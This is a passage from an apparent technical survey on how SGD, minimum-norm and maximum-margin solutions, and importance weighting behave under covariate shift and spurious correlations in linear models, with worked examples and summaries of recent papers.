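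The requirement on ρ is the alignment condition, meaning that the source inputs must vary reasonably strongly in every direction that a run on target data would have learned. If the source variance in one of those directions is a hundredth of the target variance, training requires a hundred times as many source examples. The condition does not apply to the target's remaining directions, because the target run would not have learned them either.

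Fine-tuning relaxes the condition. If SGD continues on a smaller number of target examples after the source run, it soon corrects errors from the first stage in strong target directions, both missing signal and fitted noise. The source therefore needs to cover only the middle of the target spectrum, where directions are too weak for the few target examples to correct but strong enough to matter. As the number of target examples grows, fewer directions fall in this range.

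### A case where both stages are needed

Wu and colleagues constructed a problem in which fine-tuning saves a lot of data. The problem depends on a small number ε, which is also the excess risk to be reached on the target. For ε = 0.0001 and label noise of variance 1, it looks like this:

| Direction | True weight | Source variance | Target variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00000001 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
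| 3 to 201 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

With source data alone, the difficulty is learning the weight of direction 1. The source variance in that direction is ε², so SGD needs at least about 1/ε² examples.

With target data alone, SGD has to learn the weight in direction 2, because leaving it at zero would add 0.01 to the error, a hundred times the permitted amount. The target inputs vary just as much in 199 other directions, and SGD learns all of them at the same speed. It therefore fits noise in about 200 directions while learning one useful weight, and the variance stays above 0.0001 until there are about ε^(−1.5) examples.

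Pretraining on the source solves this. Direction 2 has variance 1 in the source, and SGD learns its weight from about 1/ε examples. The weights in directions 3 to 201 stay at exactly zero because the source inputs never vary in those directions. Fine-tuning then uses a step size of ε, which is large enough to learn direction 1, where the target variance is 1, and small enough to fit little noise in the weak directions.

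| Training data | Examples needed, counted as n/log n |
|---|---|
| Source only | 100,000,000 source |
| Target only | 1,000,000 target |
| Source, then target | 10,000 source and 184,000 target |

Up to constant factors, the first two rows give lower bounds, and the last row gives a number that is sufficient. At this ε, the saving in target examples is only about fivefold, because a logarithmic factor cancels much of the difference between ε^(−1) and ε^(−1.5).

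The saving depends on what the source contains. If the second true weight were in direction 3 instead of direction 2, pretraining would provide no information about it, and fine-tuning would involve the same 200 directions as before.

### Simulations with three degrees of alignment

To test the theory, Wu and colleagues ran SGD on problems with 200 directions, source eigenvalues i^(−2) and target eigenvalues i^(−1.5). They then reversed the order of the first k source eigenvalues, so the strongest target direction had a source variance of only 1/k². The true weights were 1 in the first k directions and 1/i in the rest, and the noise had variance 1. They tuned every step size and averaged over 20 runs. Fine-tuning started from a model trained on 5,000 source examples.

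| k | Target-to-source ratio in direction 1 | Source data only | Fine-tuning on target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | Matched training on target data | Not needed |
| 10 | 100 | Clearly worse | A few target examples closed the gap |
| 20 | 400 | Far worse | Needed almost as many target examples as training from zero |

A ratio of 25 in the most important direction did little harm. These results come from one family of synthetic problems that meets the theorem's assumptions, so they show that the alignment condition matters in practice, but not how well real datasets meet it.

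### The best that any method could do

SGD may do badly on a shifted target either because it is a poor method or because the source data lack the necessary information. To tell which, we need to know the error of the best possible method. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived that error for every pair of source and target covariances in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*.

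Suppose all that is known about the true weights is that their length is at most 1. For any method, consider the true weights for which it does worst. If source and target have the same eigenvectors, the excess risk there is at least

max Σᵢ λ̃ᵢ / (1/fᵢ + nλᵢ/σ²), over all fᵢ ≥ 0 that add up to 1/π²

Each fraction is the error that remains in a weight with prior variance fᵢ after the learner has seen n noisy source examples. The problem is hardest when the prior variance is concentrated where the target varies a lot and the source examples give little information. The bound applies to every method, including nonlinear methods and methods that know both covariances.

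A linear method attains it up to a constant. It averages xᵢyᵢ over the training examples, multiplies by the inverse of the source covariance, and then multiplies by a matrix A, called a preconditioner. Without A this would be an unbiased estimate of the true weights. With shared eigenvectors, A simply keeps a share aᵢ of the estimate in each direction, and the best shares minimise

maxᵢ λ̃ᵢ(1 − aᵢ)² + (c/n) Σᵢ λ̃ᵢaᵢ²/λᵢ

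The first term is the bias for the worst true weights and the second is the variance. The constant c depends on the noise and on the size of the signal. If B is the bias at the optimum, no share needs to be larger than it takes to keep λ̃ᵢ(1 − aᵢ)² at B, so

aᵢ = 1 − √(B/λ̃ᵢ) if λ̃ᵢ is above B, and 0 otherwise

For B = 0.01, the method keeps 90% of the estimate in a direction with target variance 1, half in a direction with target variance 0.04, and nothing in a direction with target variance 0.01 or less. The source variances affect the method only through B. By contrast, how much SGD learns in a direction depends on the source variance and not on the target variance.

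The optimal method needs the source and target covariance matrices. One can estimate these from unlabelled inputs, but only with many inputs from each distribution. *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift* had already derived essentially the same estimator, and proved for various sources and targets that it is within a constant factor of the best nonlinear method. The newer result covers every pair of covariances.

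### When SGD is as good as the best method

Liu and colleagues describe SGD as a crude preconditioner. It keeps nearly all of the true weight in the source's head and nearly none in its tail, much as principal component regression does explicitly. SGD requires neither covariance matrix, except for the information used to choose a step size.

Whether it is good enough depends on three exponents. The source eigenvalues are i⁻ᵃ with a > 1. The true weights satisfy

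Σᵢ λᵢ^(1−s) (w*ᵢ)² ≤ 1

so a larger s means that more of the signal lies in the head, and s = 1 only limits the length of the weights. The target variances are proportional to λᵢ^(1+r). If r = 0, the ratio of target to source variance stays bounded, while a negative r means that the target has a heavier tail than the source.

Other papers use these letters differently. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, r is half of Liu and colleagues' s. Neither quantity is related to the effective rank r_k in the theory of benign overfitting, or to the target variances that Tripuraneni and colleagues write as rᵢ.

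If SGD learns the first k directions, the variance on the target is about k^(1−ra)/n when r is below 1/a, and the worst-case bias is about k^(−a(r+s)). The two are equal when

k = n^(1/(1+sa))

which gives an excess risk of n^(−a(r+s)/(1+sa)). When r is above 1/a, the excess risk falls as 1/n. The next table gives the results for a = 2 and s = 1, without constants and logarithms.

| Target variances | r | Excess risk falls as | With a million examples |
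|---|---|---|---|
| i^(−3.2) | 0.6 | n^(−1) | 0.000001 |
| i^(−2), as in the source | 0 | n^(−0.67) | 0.0001 |
| i^(−1.5) | −0.25 | n^(−0.5) | 0.001 |
| i^(−1.2) | −0.4 | n^(−0.4) | 0.004 |

The best k does not depend on r, even though the shift makes the problem harder or easier. Tuning the step size on source data therefore also gives the right number of directions for all these targets, up to logarithmic factors. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) gives a similar result for two-stage training, with ridge regression on the source followed by one pass of SGD on the target. The error falls at the best possible rate, and the best ridge penalty for the first stage does not depend on the target task.

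SGD can still fall short, because one pass cannot lower the cut-off much below 1/n, which limits k to about n^(1/a). This is enough to reach the best k if

s ≥ 1 − 1/a

and in that case Liu and colleagues proved that SGD is optimal up to logarithms. The condition is the same as without a shift. It concerns how much of the signal lies in the source's tail, not how different the target is.

Optimal here means optimal among methods that use only source data. Source data can still be less useful than target data, and in the last row of the table no such method can avoid the slow rate.

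### What momentum adds

Momentum speeds up SGD's progress in weak directions, where successive gradients mostly agree. Liu and colleagues analyse a version that keeps two sets of weights. It updates one with ordinary steps and the other with longer steps along the same gradients, and it computes each new gradient at a mixture of the two. If both step sizes are the same, the method is ordinary SGD.

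With momentum, SGD is optimal up to logarithmic factors for all s above (a − 1)²/(a(2a − 1)). For a = 2, this lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/6. The number of directions that one pass can learn rises from about n^0.5 to about n^0.75, or from 1,000 to 32,000 with a million examples. If s = 0.3, the best number is about 5,600, which SGD can reach only with momentum. When s is above 1/2, plain SGD can already learn the best number of directions, so momentum does not improve the rate.

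Momentum matters more when the target inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose every target input is a multiple of one fixed vector that has a component along every source direction. The errors from all the unlearned directions can then add up in a single prediction, so learning more of them helps, and the best k rises to n^(1/(sa)). In this case, plain SGD is optimal only for s ≥ 1, and SGD with momentum only for s above a/(2a − 1), which is 2/3 when a = 2.

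This case is also an exception to the rule that tuning on the source is good enough. With a = 2, s = 1 and a million examples, the best number of directions is about 100 on the source and about 1,000 on this target. Since the cut-off is at 1/(ηN), reaching ten times as many directions requires a step size 100 times as large, and nothing in the source data indicates that this is necessary.

### Target error that stays flat and then falls

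The target error can also stall while the source error keeps falling. In an example by Liu and colleagues, the target inputs vary equally in the first d₀ directions, and the true weights have length at most 1. With a = 2, d₀ = 100 and r = 0, the target variance is 0.0001 in each of the first 100 directions and i⁻² in each later direction i. SGD learns roughly n^(1/3) directions, which gives these worst-case errors, again without constants and logarithms.

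| Source examples | Directions learned | Excess risk, source | Excess risk, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

Increasing the data from a thousand to a million examples reduces the source error by a factor of 100 but doesn't improve the target error, because the whole signal might lie in one of the first 100 directions that is still missing. Once none of those directions is missing, the target error falls at the same rate as the source error.

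Liu and colleagues compare this with "emergence" in large language models, where performance on some task improves suddenly beyond a certain scale. The comparison is loose, because the curve in the linear example bends but does not jump, and its flat part is specific to the worst case. If the true weights are instead spread evenly over the first 100 directions, the missing signal shrinks steadily, and half of it is gone by about 125,000 examples.

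### Labels that come from another model

The theory so far assumes that source and target have the same true weights. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, studied one-pass SGD when part of the training data has labels from a flawed model. The real and synthetic inputs have the same distribution, but the true weights are w* for the real data and w* + δ for the synthetic data.

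If a fraction p of a shuffled dataset is synthetic, SGD converges towards w* + pδ, and the excess risk on real data settles at about

p² δᵀΣδ

With 10% synthetic data and δᵀΣδ = 1, it never falls much below 0.01, however large the dataset. In a related model, Li and Zou found that adding features can make this worse, because a larger model reproduces more of the difference between the two sets of weights.

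Training on the synthetic data first and the real data second removes this floor. Training on the real data multiplies the error δᵢ in each direction by about e^(−ηNλᵢ), so the error goes to zero as the amount of real data grows. With limited real data, the synthetic labels still determine the weights in weak directions. This helps if those weights are closer to the true weights than zero is. If the true weight is 1 and synthetic training gives 0.8 on average with a variance of 0.05, the starting point has a mean squared error of 0.09, compared with 1 when starting from zero.

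Li and Zou proved an exact version of this condition. Synthetic pretraining helps if and only if its starting point has a smaller average error than the original one after both go through the same real-data updates. They measure that error with the covariance of the real data, but the same argument works for a shifted test set if Σ_T replaces that covariance. Synthetic data that make no difference on the source may therefore help or harm on a target that varies more in the weak directions.

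*Mixed-Sample SGD* (Deng and Kpotufe, 2025) presents another method, which adapts the mix of source and target examples during training and has guarantees for both convergence and target error.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a student model trained by one-pass SGD, using only a teacher model's predictions as labels. The teacher was itself trained by SGD on noisy data. The student copies the teacher's errors in full in the directions it learns, but only a small share of them in the rest. For instance, if the student learns a tenth of the teacher's weight in some tail direction, the mean square of the noise there falls to a hundredth of the teacher's. The student can therefore be more accurate than its teacher when the signal is confined to the head.

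They did not study shifted inputs, but filtering noise out of the tail weights should help more when the test data varies in the tail. The same filtering does harm if the tail contains signal.

If the teacher lacks a feature that is uncorrelated with the features it has, its labels do not depend on that feature. The student then learns a weight of zero for the feature, even with unlimited data and even if the student's own inputs include it. The resulting error is proportional to the feature's variance on the target.

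## Features whose relation to the label changes

A mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its X-rays may correlate with disease there but not at another hospital. A linear model trained at the first hospital gives the mark some weight, and that weight is wrong at the second, however precise the estimate. The mark is called a spurious feature, or shortcut. A stable feature predicts the label in the same way at both hospitals.

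### What model shift adds to the error

If w* and v* are the best weights on source and target, model shift adds a shift term, (w* − v*)ᵀ Σ_T (w* − v*), and a cross term to the average excess risk on the target. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the cross term in the formula of Mallinar and colleagues is at most twice the square root of bias times shift. The total is therefore at least

(√shift − √bias)² + variance

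With a shift term of 1 and a bias of 0.01, the excess risk is at least 0.81. As the source data grow and the bias vanishes, the excess risk approaches the full shift term. A training procedure could avoid this excess risk only by misestimating the source relation by about the right amount in the right direction, and that direction cannot be determined from source data.

Suppose the label is 1 or −1. The stable feature is the label plus noise of variance 1. The spurious feature is also 1 or −1, and it agrees with the label 90% of the time in the source and 10% in the target. The best weights on the source are 0.26 for the stable feature and 0.59 for the spurious one, with a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 0.50 using the stable feature alone. On the target, the same weights have an error of 1.65, which is worse than always predicting zero.

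Since these source inputs vary in every direction, only one weight vector is optimal on the source, and every good training procedure approaches it. The optimiser can affect the result only when several weight vectors fit the source equally well.

### Two features that both predict the training label

Let every training input be y·(a, b), where y is the label, a is the size of the stable feature and b that of the spurious one. Any weights with aw₁ + bw₂ = 1 fit all the data. GD from zero can move only along (a, b), so it ends at

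(a, b)/(a² + b²)

If the spurious feature flips its sign in the target, the inputs become y·(a, −b) and the prediction is

y·(a² − b²)/(a² + b²)

The prediction has the wrong sign whenever b exceeds a. As with any minimum-norm solution, it depends on the units of the features. With a = 1 and b = 2, the prediction is −0.6y. Recording the spurious feature in a unit four times larger makes b = 0.5, and the prediction becomes 0.6y. More data of the same kind would change neither result.

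### Logistic loss and the maximum-margin classifier

Classifiers usually minimise logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y·wᵀx is the example's margin, which is positive when the classification is correct. If some weights classify every training example correctly, the data are separable, and scaling those weights up always lowers the loss. Training then makes the weights grow without limit while their direction converges.

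Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that GD with a small enough step size follows

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder

where ŵ has the smallest Euclidean norm of all weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. It is called the maximum-margin classifier because its boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded.

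This happens because each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m), where m is its margin. As the margins grow, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient. The weights end up pointing in the direction of a positive combination of those examples, which is the condition that defines ŵ. Unlike with squared loss, the starting weights do not affect this direction in the limit, because the weights grow until their starting values are negligible by comparison.

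The minimum-norm interpolator makes every margin exactly 1, while the maximum-margin classifier allows larger margins. For inputs (1, 0) and (3, 1), both with label 1, the interpolator has weights (1, −2), while the maximum-margin classifier has weights (1, 0) and margins of 1 and 3. In the earlier two-feature example the two solutions coincide, so training with logistic loss leads to the same mistake when b exceeds a. The two solutions are also closely related when weights far outnumber examples, as *Task Shift* (2025) notes. The data are then almost always separable, and the interpolator separates them, according to *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021).

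Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the limit holds for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power of the margin, and fails for losses with heavier tails.

### When some training examples break the correlation

In real data, the shortcut usually fails for a minority of examples. Suppose both features have size 1 and the spurious one agrees with the label 90% of the time. An exact fit must predict y for both y·(1, 1) and y·(1, −1), and only the weights (1, 0) do so. The maximum-margin classifier has the same weights. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts from the puzzle that a few counterexamples should be enough to eliminate the shortcut, yet real classifiers rely on shortcuts even when the stable feature determines the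 label.

Part of the answer is that GD takes time to unlearn the shortcut. The source inputs have an eigenvalue of 1.8 in the direction where the features agree and 0.2 in the direction where they disagree. GD learns the first direction sooner, and this gives the spurious feature a positive weight. With squared loss and very small steps, that weight at training time t is

½(e^(−0.2t) − e^(−1.8t))

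It peaks at 0.34 and falls to 0.009 by t = 20.

Logistic-type losses take far longer. With exponential loss, e^(−m), gradient flow in this example has an exact solution. The spurious weight rises to ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.10 and stays there, while the stable weight grows roughly as ln t. The ratio of spurious to stable weight is 0.17 at t = 1,000 and still 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. The model classifies flipped examples correctly, but at t = 1,000 a spurious value six times as large as in training would reverse its prediction.

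Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. They proved that the ratio falls as 1/ln t in a class of such problems, and that it falls more slowly when the correlation is stronger. To isolate the effect in neural networks, they copied the majority examples until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Copying examples does not change the maximum-margin classifier, but the networks became more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature.

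A ridge penalty can have the same effect as stopping early. In the two-feature example with squared loss, a penalty of 0.1 gives a stable weight of 0.81 and a spurious weight of 0.14. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, measured how strongly a model's output still follows the original label after its stable inputs are replaced by unrelated ones. Least squares without a penalty shows no such dependence, on average over the label noise, when there are enough examples to determine all the weights. Random-feature regression with far more features than examples does show this dependence, even without an explicit penalty, because it behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty. The size of this hidden penalty depends on the nonlinear function applied to the features. For 2,000 examples with 800 inputs, the penalty was about 0.05 for tanh,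 a common choice, and the model clearly relied on the spurious inputs. For a nearly linear function, it was about 0.005, and the model relied on them very little.

### How memorising brings the shortcut back

Extra features also allow a model to fit the counterexamples one by one. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, with a stable feature of size 1 and a spurious feature of size 2 that agrees with the label for 900 of them. Each example also has a noise component of squared length S, in a direction in which no other example varies. High-dimensional noise behaves roughly like this, because the noise in different examples hardly overlaps. The minimum-norm interpolator then makes the following predictions for new examples, as multiples of the correct label.

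| S | From the stable feature | From the spurious feature | New majority example | New minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.76 | −0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 | −0.14 |

The interpolator is also the maximum-margin classifier here, so the table applies to both losses. Changing the prediction for one example by q through its private noise adds q²/S to the squared norm. When S is large enough, using the large spurious feature for the 900 majority examples and memorising the other 100 requires a smaller norm than fitting all 1,000 with the stable feature.

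For very large S, new minority examples come out wrong if

b²(2p − 1) > a²

where p is the majority's share of the training data. The first GD step from zero already reflects this condition. It moves the weights along the average of label times input, which is (a, b(2p − 1)), and so adds a² to the prediction through the stable feature and b²(2p − 1) through the spurious one. With p = 0.9, the spurious feature must be at least 1.12 times as large as the stable one. If the groups are equal in size, it gets no weight at all in this example.

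In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) proved a related result for data with a noisy stable feature and an almost noiseless spurious feature that agrees with the label for at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples. With enough noise features, the maximum-margin classifier gets at least two-thirds of some group wrong. With no noise features and extra weight on the minority in the loss, the worst group's error can be below a quarter.

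The proof compares how many examples a model must memorise under each strategy. When the noise in the stable feature has variance 1, the feature points to the wrong label for 16% of examples, so a model that relies on it must memorise a fixed share of the whole training set. A model that relies on the shortcut must memorise only the minority. The squared norm grows in proportion to the number of examples memorised, so relying on the shortcut gives a smaller norm when the minority is small enough. The theorem's constants are extreme, requiring at least 100 minority examples and hence over 200,000 examples in all.

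The experiments used milder imbalances. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, which is much rarer among men. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A third, synthetic dataset had 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority. All the models were trained with extra weight on minority examples.

| Dataset | Worst-group error, best smaller model | Worst-group error, models that fit all the training data |
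|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | About 55% |

Average error, however, fell as model size increased. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the synthetic spurious feature with pure noise, larger models no longer did worse on the worst group. This suggests that the spurious feature, and not size alone, caused the problem. Smaller models did well only with the extra weight on the minority, and without it worst-group error was high at every model size.

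Nagarajan and colleagues showed that memorising noise is not essential to the argument. They kept the stable features fully predictive and compared two norms: the norm needed to separate all the training examples with stable features alone, and the norm needed to separate only the minority. On MNIST digits passed through random features, the required norm grew with the number of examples, so the minority needed much less. A classifier can then save norm by handling the majority with the shortcut. If R is the ratio of the minority norm to the full norm and the spurious feature has size 1, its weight in the maximum-margin classifier lies between

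1 − 2√R and 1/R − 1

At R = 0.01 the weight is at least 0.8, and flipping the feature lowers a margin of 1 to −0.6 or less. At R = 0.9 the weight is at most 0.11. For R around 0.5, the bounds hardly restrict the weight. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the norms a geometric skew. They also proved that, in this class of problems, linear models trained by GD do not rely on the shortcut when both skews are absent.

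### Margins and the choice of loss

A model can rely on a shortcut even when it has fewer weights than training examples. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature was the label itself. Another, the shortcut, was ten times as large and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The rest were noise. The classifier fitted all the training data, but on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40% even after 50,000 passes.

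Puli and colleagues attribute this to the maximum-margin solution. In d dimensions, adding up the noise vectors of the k minority examples, each multiplied by its label, gives a weight vector that raises those examples' margins by an amount proportional to d. For a fixed k, it changes the other margins by only about √d. The classifier can therefore memorise the minority with comparatively little effect on the majority. They proved that the shortcut contributes more than the stable feature if the shortcut is large enough, the minority is under a tenth of the data, and d exceeds a constant times k log(3n), where n is the number of examples. These conditions can hold when d is less than n.

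It is less clear that they explain the experiment. With about 300 noise features and 100 minority examples, the private-noise calculation gives the stable feature a contribution of 0.55 and the shortcut 0.36. It favours the stable feature even without accounting for the overlap between examples, which should make memorising harder. The slow convergence of logistic loss probably explains part of the failure.

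The same paper proved that when n exceeds d, any linear classifier that gives every training example the same positive margin uses only the stable feature. An exact fit with squared loss gives every example a margin of 1, so least squares would have found the stable feature exactly in this experiment. When d exceeds n, many fits have equal margins, and the one with the smallest norm can again rely on the shortcut, as the table for private noise shows.

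Puli and colleagues also modified logistic loss to penalise large margins. Across four versions, worst-group accuracy rose from 71% to between 76% and 81% on Waterbirds, and from 73% to between 79% and 83% on CelebA. These are averages over two training runs, with settings chosen using group labels.

Controlling margins does not always remove the shortcut. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks with squared loss on data in clusters, where the shortcut determines the largest clusters. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1, the trained model's output at the centre of a cluster with share π of the data is, apart from its sign,

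π/(π + s)

where s is the average variance within clusters in each direction. With s = 0.1, the output is 0.82 for a cluster with 45% of the data and 0.33 for one with 5%. With s = 0.001, both are at least 0.98. Lim and colleagues conclude that the maximum-margin solution is not the only major cause of shortcut learning. Their formula describes the best linear fit to unlimited source data, so the shortcut's influence here does not come from a choice among exact fits. It is a form of model shift, because a target with clusters of equal size has different best weights.

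### When no exact fit is robust

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that in some problems no learning rule can find a better exact fit. Their training data come from two known environments, such as two hospitals. Each input is the label times (c + θs), plus Gaussian noise, where c is the stable direction and s is the spurious one. The number θ is 1 in one environment and has a different value in the other. A classifier's robust error is its highest error over all θ between −1 and 1.

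For suitable signal strengths and enough dimensions, any learning rule that separates the training data by a set margin, however small, has a robust error of at least one half, with probability at least 99%. Yet there is a classifier that both fits the data and is robust. A learning rule cannot use the data to tell it apart from the many other exact fits, because c and s point in random directions in a space with very many dimensions.

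The proof first shows that any part of the weights outside the span of the training inputs has almost no effect on accuracy. Within the span, the classifier is a weighted sum of training examples. Fitting the examples from the first environment requires enough total weight on them, which adds the spurious direction s to the classifier. If s contributes at least as much as c, some θ between −1 and 0 cancels the signal, and the classifier does no better than guessing.

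Giving up the exact fit solves the problem. Suppose θ is 1 in the first environment and ½ in the second. The average of label times input is then roughly c + s in the first and c + ½s in the second. Subtracting half of the first average from the second leaves ½c, with no spurious part. But the resulting classifier gives the first environment's examples negative weight, so in high dimensions it tends to misclassify them.

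Wald and colleagues' method trains one classifier per environment, then uses held-out data to combine them so that their average output on positive examples is the same in both environments. In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, the method's accuracy improved as the number of dimensions increased. Several standard methods for removing spurious features lost their advantage once they fitted all the training data.

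The theorem shows only that such problems exist, so a given dataset may not be one. The two-stage method also requires a record of which environment each example came from.

### When larger models do well on minorities

In Sagawa and colleagues' synthetic experiments, larger models did worse on the worst group only when the majority was large enough and the spurious feature was no noisier than the stable one. When the groups were the same size, the larger models did better on the worst group than every smaller one.

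Discarding majority examples until the groups were equal had a similar effect on real images. A large network trained on 3.4% of the CelebA data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best smaller model trained on all of it. Average error was about 11% for both. A large model can therefore learn the stable feature, at least when using the shortcut to fit the majority no longer reduces the norm.

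SGD can also favour the shortcut when the stable feature is not linear. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed one-pass SGD on a two-layer network with logistic loss. The label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, which no linear function can express, while a third input agrees with the label in all but a minority of examples. SGD learns the third input first, after which most examples have large margins and contribute little to the gradient. If the minority's share shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with about as much data as SGD would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut. When the minority's share stays constant, preliminary experiments suggest that the network eventually learns the rule but also keeps the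 shortcut.

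## Whether reweighting or ridge regression changes the outcome

A learner who knows how the target inputs differ from the source inputs can try to correct for the difference during training. The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by

q(x) = density of x in the target / density of x in the source

An input that is three times as common in the target then counts three times as much. Under covariate shift, for any fixed model,

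E_S[q(x) · loss] = E_T[loss]

so the weighted training loss is on average the loss on the target. Estimating q takes unlabelled inputs from both distributions but no target labels. The difficulty is that an interpolator has zero loss on every training example, and zero times any importance weight is still zero.

### Why an exact fit ignores importance weights

With squared loss and importance weights qᵢ, GD repeats

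wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σᵢ qᵢ (xᵢᵀwₜ − yᵢ) xᵢ

Each importance weight qᵢ changes how far the model's weights move along xᵢ, but not the direction. If the model's weights start at zero, they therefore stay in the span of the training inputs. That span contains only one interpolator, the minimum-norm one, so any run that reaches zero training error ends at it, whatever the importance weights are.

Suppose there are two training examples, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), both with label 3. The next table shows gradient flow starting from zero, first with equal importance weights and then with the first example weighted nine times as much as the second.

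| Training time | Importance weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Importance weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.78, 0.78, 1.55) | (1.19, 0.20, 1.39) |
| 10 | (1.00, 1.00, 2.00) | (1.12, 0.79, 1.90) |
| 50 | (1.00, 1.00, 2.00) | (1.00, 1.00, 2.00) |

Importance weights have a large effect early in training, but they only slow convergence and don't change the final solution. The exception is a weight of exactly zero, which removes the example. Without the second example, GD ends at (1.5, 0, 1.5).

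Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that the end point also stays the same when the importance weights change during training, provided that each settles at a positive value and the steps are small enough. This covers many methods that repeatedly raise the importance of the examples or groups with the highest loss. They demonstrated the result by training a linear model with 784 weights on six MNIST images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. Plain training, importance weighting and a method that targets the worst group all converged to the same weights.

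The results on minimum-norm interpolation under covariate shift therefore apply to weighted training too. Tang and colleagues give this as a reason to study the plain interpolator.

### Classification losses

Logistic loss never reaches zero, so the argument above does not apply directly. For large margins m, however, the loss is close to e^(−m), and

q e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln q))

Multiplying an example's loss by q has the same effect as lowering its margin by ln q. For q = 100 that is 4.6, which matters less as the margins grow without limit. On separable data, the direction of the weights still converges to the maximum-margin classifier. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this effect.

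Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with ratios of importance weights from 256:1 to 1:256. At first the ratio strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relation, even when 5% of the training labels were wrong.

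The effect of importance weights can take a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. People usually fine-tune it for three or four passes, but with extreme importance weights its predictions took over 100 passes to settle. Importance weights may therefore matter in practice simply because training is short. Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect, since it changes which points the model must fit.

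Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the problem to the exponential tail of the loss. They replaced it with a tail that falls as a power of the margin, such as 1/m. Since

q/m = 1/(m/q)

an importance weight now divides the margin by q instead of subtracting a constant from it, and this effect does not fade as the margins grow. For two perpendicular inputs of equal length, minimising 1/m₁ + q/m₂ at a fixed norm gives

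m₂/m₁ = q^(1/3)

so an importance weight of 8 doubles the second example's margin relative to the first.

If the target has equal numbers of both classes but the training data has ten times as many examples of one, each example of the rare class needs about ten times the margin for the two classes to contribute equally to the model's weights. Because of the cube root, that requires an importance weight of about 1,000, not the 10 given by the density ratio. Wang and colleagues proved that cubed importance weights can bring the error on the balanced target to zero in high-dimensional problems where the maximum-margin classifier is wrong at least one time in eight.

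They also trained image networks until the networks fitted all the training data. Test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with weighted cross-entropy, the usual loss with an exponential tail. The method performed about as well as other losses designed for unequal classes, so it is mainly interesting because it identifies the cause of the failure.

### Stopping short of an exact fit

Importance weights also matter if training never reaches an exact fit. With a ridge penalty α, the solution becomes

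Xᵀ(XXᵀ + αQ⁻¹)⁻¹Y

where Q is the diagonal matrix of importance weights, scaled to add up to 1. In effect, each example has its own penalty α/qᵢ, and the model fits important examples more closely. In the two-example problem with importance weights 0.9 and 0.1, a penalty of 0.1 gives (1.13, 0.63, 1.75), compared with (0.94, 0.94, 1.88) for equal importance weights. A penalty of 0.001 gives (1.00, 0.99, 2.00), almost the exact fit.

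Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide neural networks with squared loss. If a penalised, weighted network has a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of plain training by at most a constant times √ε. So if the penalty leaves the training loss close to zero, the importance weights have little effect on the predictions.

In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a penalty on squared weights restored part of the effect of reweighting. Dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, did not, presumably because it does not stop the weights from growing. They object that with a penalty, the size of the correction depends on the penalty's strength, which is unrelated to the shift. The same objection applies to early stopping. Wang and colleagues found that early stopping improved weighted training with both kinds of loss, but Zhai and colleagues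 cite real-data benchmarks where reweighting brought no significant gain even with early stopping.

One-pass SGD need not end at an exact fit, so importance weights change its result as well. Under covariate shift, its average weighted gradient is

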